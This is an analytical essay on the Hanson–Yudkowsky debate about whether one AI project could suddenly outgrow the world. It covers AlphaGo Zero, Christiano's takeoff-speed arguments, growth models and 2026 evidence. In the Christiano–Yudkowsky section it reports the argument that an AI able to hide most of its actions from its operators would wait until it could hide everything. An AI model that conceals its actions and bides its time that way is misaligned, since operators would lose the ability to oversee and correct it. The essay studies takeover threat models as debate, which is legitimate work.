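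- Very intelligent AIs may become so persuasive that people can't protect their own beliefs and values.

These are good answers to Hanson's claim about priorities. The first also directly challenges his comparison with organisations, because firms and governments are made of humans and still depend on them. But none of the four makes a local explosion more likely, and one could accept them all and still agree with every step of the 2014 post.

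In the discussion that followed, Hanson said that by "the main reason" he had meant the best argument, whatever people's actual motives were. He thought it better to save resources until a problem was visible, when people would know more and could spend much more on it. Dai answered that the field lacked talented researchers, not money, and that saving money now would not produce more of them later. Dai added that some of the philosophical problems might take a century to solve, and quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance that human labour would become obsolete at about 15% within ten years and 35% within twenty. Hanson called these predictions crazy and offered to bet against them. By this point they were mostly arguing about when advanced AI would arrive rather than whether one project would pull ahead.

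### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, its strongest Go program so far. Earlier versions learned from expert games and used one neural network to suggest good moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and started with only the rules. It played against itself, searching ahead from each position to find better moves than the network would have picked on its own. The network then learned to predict those moves and the eventual winner, which improved the next round of searching. After three days of this training, the program played at a superhuman level.

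*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that AlphaGo Zero counts against Hanson's position in three ways. First, a simpler architecture produced a stronger player, although Hanson had said that architecture matters much less than accumulated detail. Second, the program played better without the centuries of human knowledge about Go. Third, one laboratory got far ahead without buying specialised parts from a wide market of suppliers. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, this was because of Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

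He was also struck by how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human. They had done so without recursive self-improvement, the process he had relied on in his 2008 arguments. He wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between himself and Hanson.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but he pointed out that humans had needed centuries to learn to play it well. If Hanson now thought the real world was full of facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly, Yudkowsky wanted him to state this assumption openly so that people could look for evidence against it.

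Hanson replied that foom would require fast progress across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at specific things, such as sorting algorithms for ordering lists and linear regression for making predictions in many fields. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but he saw no reason to think it was the last tool anyone would need, or close to the last.

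Hanson also clarified that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool. But people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, he argued, and the main difficulty there is managing the complexity. One capable program that mostly uses one simple tool is therefore weak evidence of how complicated a broadly capable system has to be. Broad systems themselves, including the human brain, would be better evidence. He accepted that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

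Readers thought Hanson was dismissing the evidence too easily. One pointed out that earlier game programs had needed a lot of knowledge specific to their game, which AlphaGo Zero had replaced with learning. Hanson answered that he was treating this as the difference between having $N$ simple general tools and having $N+1$. But this assumes the new tool is about as general as the old ones. A method that can learn to do the work of many tools could be worth much more than one extra tool.

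One reader argued that humans never evolved separate mental modules for physics, chemistry or computer science, and that these abilities all arose together from something else. Another compared the mind to a toolbox, which has no special tool for building wardrobes or chests of drawers but has saws and screwdrivers that can be used to build both. A mind could likewise be highly modular and still acquire many sciences at once, so the breadth of human ability doesn't refute Hanson. It does weaken his claim that progress has to come one module at a time, because a single missing module might be holding back many abilities.

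The comparison with chimpanzees came up again in McCluskey's comment on Yudkowsky's post. McCluskey had become more confident in Hanson's view that culture explains the human advantage. He cited a book in which Joseph Henrich says that three-year-old humans score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most IQ-like tests, and do better only at learning from others. He asked why a great improvement in general intelligence would be so hard to see at that age. One possible answer is that human brains mature more slowly, so the improvement might appear later.

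In December 2017 DeepMind showed that the method worked beyond Go. After a day of training, a version called AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, and it also mastered shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A commenter who had expected conventional search to win then roughly estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much raw computing power as Stockfish, or about 12 doublings. If each doubling was worth 20 rating points, Stockfish would have gained about 240 points from the same power, enough to score 80% against its slower self, which was slightly better than AlphaZero had done.

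The 20 points were a guess, and Stockfish could not have run well on Google's chips, but the estimate shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a better design from that of more hardware. AlphaZero's range is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky, since the same design mastered three games, although it had to train separately for each.

Yudkowsky's inference therefore holds only if other important tasks are enough like Go. In a game, the program has the exact rules, each practice game takes little time or money, and there is always a clear result. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself, more than a hundred times the 44,000 or so that a person would play at two a day for sixty years. That much practice is feasible when a game takes seconds, but an AI cannot run 5 million companies or medical trials to see which succeed. To learn as quickly outside games, it would need accurate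 simulations, or a way to learn much more from each attempt.

Hanson's inference holds only if broad ability keeps depending on many different tools, even as single tools become able to learn more. One reader who leaned towards Hanson's side said they would change their mind if scientists agreed that the human brain is fairly simple and uniform, or if AI systems became steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complicated. AlphaGo Zero could be the start of such a trend, but it was only one case.

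How much AlphaGo Zero should have changed someone's mind also depended on how likely they already thought foom was. If AlphaGo Zero was, say, three times as likely to appear in a world heading for foom as in one that was not, someone who had put foom at 1% should have moved to about 3%, and someone who had put it at 10% should have moved to 25%. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore have agreed about the strength of the evidence and still disagreed about how likely foom was.

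The evidence that a single laboratory could pull ahead was weaker still. DeepMind published its method, and a lead that depends on special chips lasts only until other firms get comparable ones. After Yudkowsky made a similar argument about the original AlphaGo in 2016, a reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that Google had needed few resources. If such a program did something commercially valuable, its owner could not charge customers more than it would cost them to build their own. Simple designs that work this well can improve very fast, but they are also the easiest for rivals to copy.

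## Takeoff-speed debates and the evidence since 2018

From 2018, people argued less about whether one small project could outgrow the world and more about how smoothly AI would improve, a shift Paul Christiano did a lot to bring about. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and argues that the acceleration is more likely. This contrast combines the question of how fast AI will improve with the question of how widely the improvement will be spread, and much of the later debate is confusing because people kept combining them.

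Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, roughly six times the normal rate today of about 3%, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the economy. If a project can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasons, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. The project that hopes to take over would then enter a crowded and very rich industry.

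In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the post and then argued with Christiano in a live chat, which MIRI (2021) published that November. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects that a forerunner with 95% of the technology often has far less than 10% of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. A small gain in ability can also change what an AI has reason to do. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators should wait to act until it can hide everything. I think this is one of his better points, because it holds even if the underlying technology improves perfectly smoothly.

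They also disagreed about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at science because evolution never selected them for it, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky answered that evolution wasn't selecting humans for science either, yet a modest change in brain design gave them physics, chemistry and engineering together. Human evolution shows that such designs exist, but it is little evidence of how suddenly engineers would find one.

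Christiano did expect AI to speed up AI research. He imagined the field's output doubling, then doubling again in six months, then in three. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit within two years. He and Yudkowsky could both call that an explosion, but Christiano thought everyone would see it coming. He said that if some system could foom in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, so the slower takeoff would have happened first.

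A foom that takes a month is still a foom in Hanson's sense, though. Christiano's case that the explosion would be shared, and not just slower, depends on his other premise, that many people will be investing heavily in the right technology. He expected investment in the trillions, and said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a year. He explained AlphaGo in the same way, saying that progress jumped because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds.

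Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the path that leads to general AI. He compared that path to the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear pile, which were odd prototypes at the edge of much larger fields. He thought somebody might spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million.

Christiano is close to Hanson on innovation. When he and Yudkowsky discussed whether valuable secrets are common, he said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, especially in large industries. But he disagreed with many of Hanson's claims about messy minds with many parts, and thought they were irrelevant to the conclusion. His case is stronger than the 2014 post's because it holds even if intelligence has a simple core, as long as several rich competitors are close to finding it and no project can get far ahead.

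Yudkowsky and Christiano soon tested their views against EfficientZero, a program announced in late 2021 that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky first suggested that the result falsified Christiano's view if it was as large as it looked. The best estimate turned out to be a fourfold gain in efficiency, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately. In the record of their conversation, both men agree that this was a small point in Christiano's favour.

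In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that a small team with a few million dollars might still beat laboratories that spend billions, but he no longer thought this the most likely outcome, because recent results had come from huge amounts of computing power. This brought him closer to Hanson on who would build AI. But he also thought that arguing with Hanson had made him too conservative about how soon AI would arrive and how early it would generalise, so he had moved further from Hanson on how hard it would be to build.

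Christiano's trust in competition also led him to a wrong prediction. He expected Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, to lose its large price markup as rivals caught up, and its shares to fall behind those of other firms exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia's sales and share price rose enormously. So one firm can keep a lead for years, even in a very valuable market. But Nvidia sold its chips to nearly everyone, so its lead in chips did not give any single AI project a lead over the others.

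### How lumpy is progress?

In March 2018, Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that one team could jump far ahead only if AI progress was unusually lumpy, and he suggested measuring this with citations. Researchers had found that dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives the same distribution in most fields. Hanson reasoned that if AI had bigger breakthroughs than other fields, its citations should be more unequal. He expected that they weren't, but he didn't present separate figures for recent machine learning.

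Hanson himself noticed one weakness in the citation evidence. Citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field, in which case every field would have the same citation curve however large its best ideas were. Another problem is that citations miss the discoveries a team doesn't publish, which are the ones a local explosion depends on.

A commenter pointed to the first nuclear bomb. Many improvements each added nothing to the largest possible explosion until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Ideas of ordinary size can therefore produce a very lumpy result, and foom depends on how lumpy the result is rather than how lumpy the ideas are.

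In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson cited the history of locomotives as further evidence. In a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, the largest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo was "a lump", but thought it no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also finds that large jumps in technology are rare, but it treats separately the cases where a measure starts at zero, such as the first working example of something. Most of Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons are of this kind.

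Hanson also used lumpiness to estimate when AI would arrive. If human-level AI needs one big discovery, and the average wait is 200 years, the chance of it arriving in any given year is 0.5%. If it needs thousands of small steps and most of them remain, the chance for next year is close to zero. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, thought that Hanson's long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people working on AI risk. Hanson's reasoning about lumpiness is sound, but he was badly wrong about how many steps remained, or how quickly people would take them.

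His best general argument came in a later post, Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, where he wrote that progress may be lumpy in a narrow field but that the lumps average out over wider ones. To see how much this depends on the fields being separate, suppose there are $N$ fields, progress in each varies by $\sigma$ from year to year, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The average then varies by

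$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

With 100 unrelated fields, the average varies only a tenth as much as a single field. With a correlation of 0.5 between fields, it varies about 71% as much, and adding more fields hardly reduces that. Energy and transport improve through many separate inventions, so Hanson's averaging probably works there. But a better general learning method improves translation, programming and mathematics at the same time.

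Hanson had already met a version of this objection in February 2019. His Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* discusses a report by Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, often from different firms, with learning a task kept separate from doing it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that deep learning usually does better when one system learns a whole task than when engineers divide it into parts. Hanson compared this argument to Marx's prediction that a few giant firms would take over the economy. Firms do grow where work needs close coordination, but otherwise smaller ones tend to be more efficient, and he thought AI researchers were ignoring this history. Shah has been right so far about the products, since a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions,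 which Drexler expected separate services to do. Hanson has done better on the structure of the industry, because several firms sell such models.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a reader scored the predictions from the published debate that events had already tested. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, the hand-built store of knowledge that Hanson had found promising, and on whether ordinary AI would come before ems. Hanson won on whether AI projects could share their improvements and on the importance of computing power. The reader judged Hanson's record slightly better overall, but thought that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw.

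The evidence on computing power is the clearest. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every six months, an increase of about 65,000 times. One commenter gave Yudkowsky a little credit because by 2023 a laptop could run a language model, even if it couldn't train one. Someone replied that models small enough for a laptop were much weaker than the best ones, and that being unable to train on a laptop was a serious limit. Another commenter thought that a paper describing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would have helped researchers in 2008 more than modern chips. Even with the right design, a project in a basement would still have needed enough hardware to train its system. The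 need for so much hardware makes a small project less likely to win, but it also leaves fewer firms able to compete.

On sharing, the scorer pointed out that most of the field had settled on transformers, so an improvement to them helps everyone. Critics answered that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and can't easily move what one model has learned into another. Engineers can average the internal numbers of two models, but usually only if both started training from the same numbers. But by then hobbyists were training small models on answers from GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model. Rivals can therefore gain a good deal from a system without seeing inside it.

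The scorer left two questions open. Language models depend heavily on human writing, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters, but they absorb it through a fairly simple general design, which fits Yudkowsky's view. One commenter thought Hanson's old admiration for Cyc showed that he had expected engineers to build each skill by hand. Most of these predictions are open to another reader's later complaint that a prediction is probably too vague to count if people still argue about how to score it afterward.

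### Can software explode by itself?

By 2023 some forecasters were predicting a takeoff that was both continuous and very fast. Astral Codex Ten summarised a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. Davidson put about a 15% chance on the move from 20% of jobs to all of them taking less than a year, even without any sudden jump.

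In 2025 the research group Forethought worked on a narrower question: whether AI could cause an explosion by improving software alone, with no new chips. The condition is that each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given computer can do. If $S$ is software efficiency and $R$ is total research, a simple version is

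$$S \propto R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} \propto S$$

The second part is that better software does more research per month. Together, the two parts give $dR/dt \propto R^{\,r}$. Growth speeds up without limit if $r$ is above one, is exponential if $r$ is exactly one, and is slower than exponential if $r$ is below one. Researchers can try to answer Yudkowsky's old question about returns on reinvested thought by measuring $r$.

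If $r$ is 1.5, an invented value, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, each later doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. The first seven doublings then take 23 months, instead of 42 at a constant pace. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. The model assumes that research requires only thinking. If researchers also need computers for experiments, extra AI workers will spend much of their time waiting for computers.

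These equations don't specify who does the research, so the explosion could happen in one laboratory or in ten. But it does make a head start matter more. If a rival follows the same curve three months behind and efficiency doubles steadily every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival. With $r = 1.5$, the leader begins about a third ahead and is roughly three and a half times as efficient after those seven doublings. That supports Yudkowsky's view that faster growth can make a small lead decisive. Still, four such rivals together would by then match the leader, even if they copied nothing from it.

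In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain algorithms might be used in AI, defended a view much closer to the original foom. He argued that language models are not the path to the most powerful AI, and that a fairly simple, more brain-like design for general intelligence is still undiscovered. A small group might find it and go from unimpressive results to superintelligence with little further work. Byrnes argued that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff needs to name a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, because progress won't be slow if one missing ingredient makes a huge difference and is easy to add.

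One critic suggested that computing power could be that bottleneck. The critic estimated that going from skilled human level to well beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power if developers adapted the design well at each size, and probably more in practice. If a large AI company found the design, it might already have 300 times the computing power used in the first experiment, but a group in a basement would first have to acquire it.

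Most of the evidence from language models doesn't bear on Byrnes's argument, because he expects the decisive system to be something else. Rob Bensinger made a related point in 2021, in the discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said that whether some reachable algorithm can do science at a human level without much computing power is a fact about the world, and he was unsure what the usual small size of innovations implied about it. The pattern is some evidence, because people have searched for such algorithms for decades and mostly found small improvements. But they had also searched for a long time before finding transformers. The more money and talent go into AI, the harder it is to believe that only one project will find a simple design, and the sooner others will copy it once they know it works.

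### What 2026 shows

Hanson's claim about modules has held up poorly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models, working with a single researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack, after experts had examined HAWK for two years. In his follow-up to the 2014 post, Hanson had used codebreaking as an example of work that depends on knowing a lot about particular codes. The model presumably did know a lot about them, but its skill came from the same general training that lets it write programs and prose, and nobody had to build a codebreaking module and add thousands of others.

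Detail may still matter as much as Hanson thought and yet be much easier to acquire. A company can train one system on a large part of what people have written and get thousands of abilities at once. This removes his reason for thinking that a broad lead has to come one skill at a time. His passing remark that software might rival human abilities in centuries was also very inaccurate.

Hanson's picture of the industry has held up much better. The leading developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, spend huge sums and employ thousands of people, unlike the small project he found implausible. They are also close together. On 28 October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, took first place in the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Twelve days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which then took first place. A firm twelve days behind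 on a benchmark may be much further behind in other ways, but these are not the years-long gaps that Bostrom took from rockets and nuclear weapons.

A leading developer's advantage can also spread to its rivals. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, that is, training their own models on the American models' outputs. One American official described this as the main reason Chinese developers had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with those developers called it one factor among several. Distillation works against a company that keeps its code and training methods secret, because the company has to show customers its model's answers to sell them. It can stop selling them, but then it gives up revenue, as Hanson said in 2014.

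This evidence comes mostly from released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. A project that stopped selling access and used its best model only for its own research would leak much less, and public rankings would not show how far ahead it was.

How much such a project would gain depends on whether its AI can do original AI research. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a direct test. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

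The 15% result on one task suggests that the strongest part of the feedback, in which AI finds better ways to make AI with little human help, had not begun with those two models. It doesn't give a value for $r$, and a model may greatly help human researchers long before it can replace them. Christiano's economic test is unresolved too. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, but neither he nor Yudkowsky would expect it to have done so by now. Christiano would expect the doubling later, and Yudkowsky never expected one before the end.
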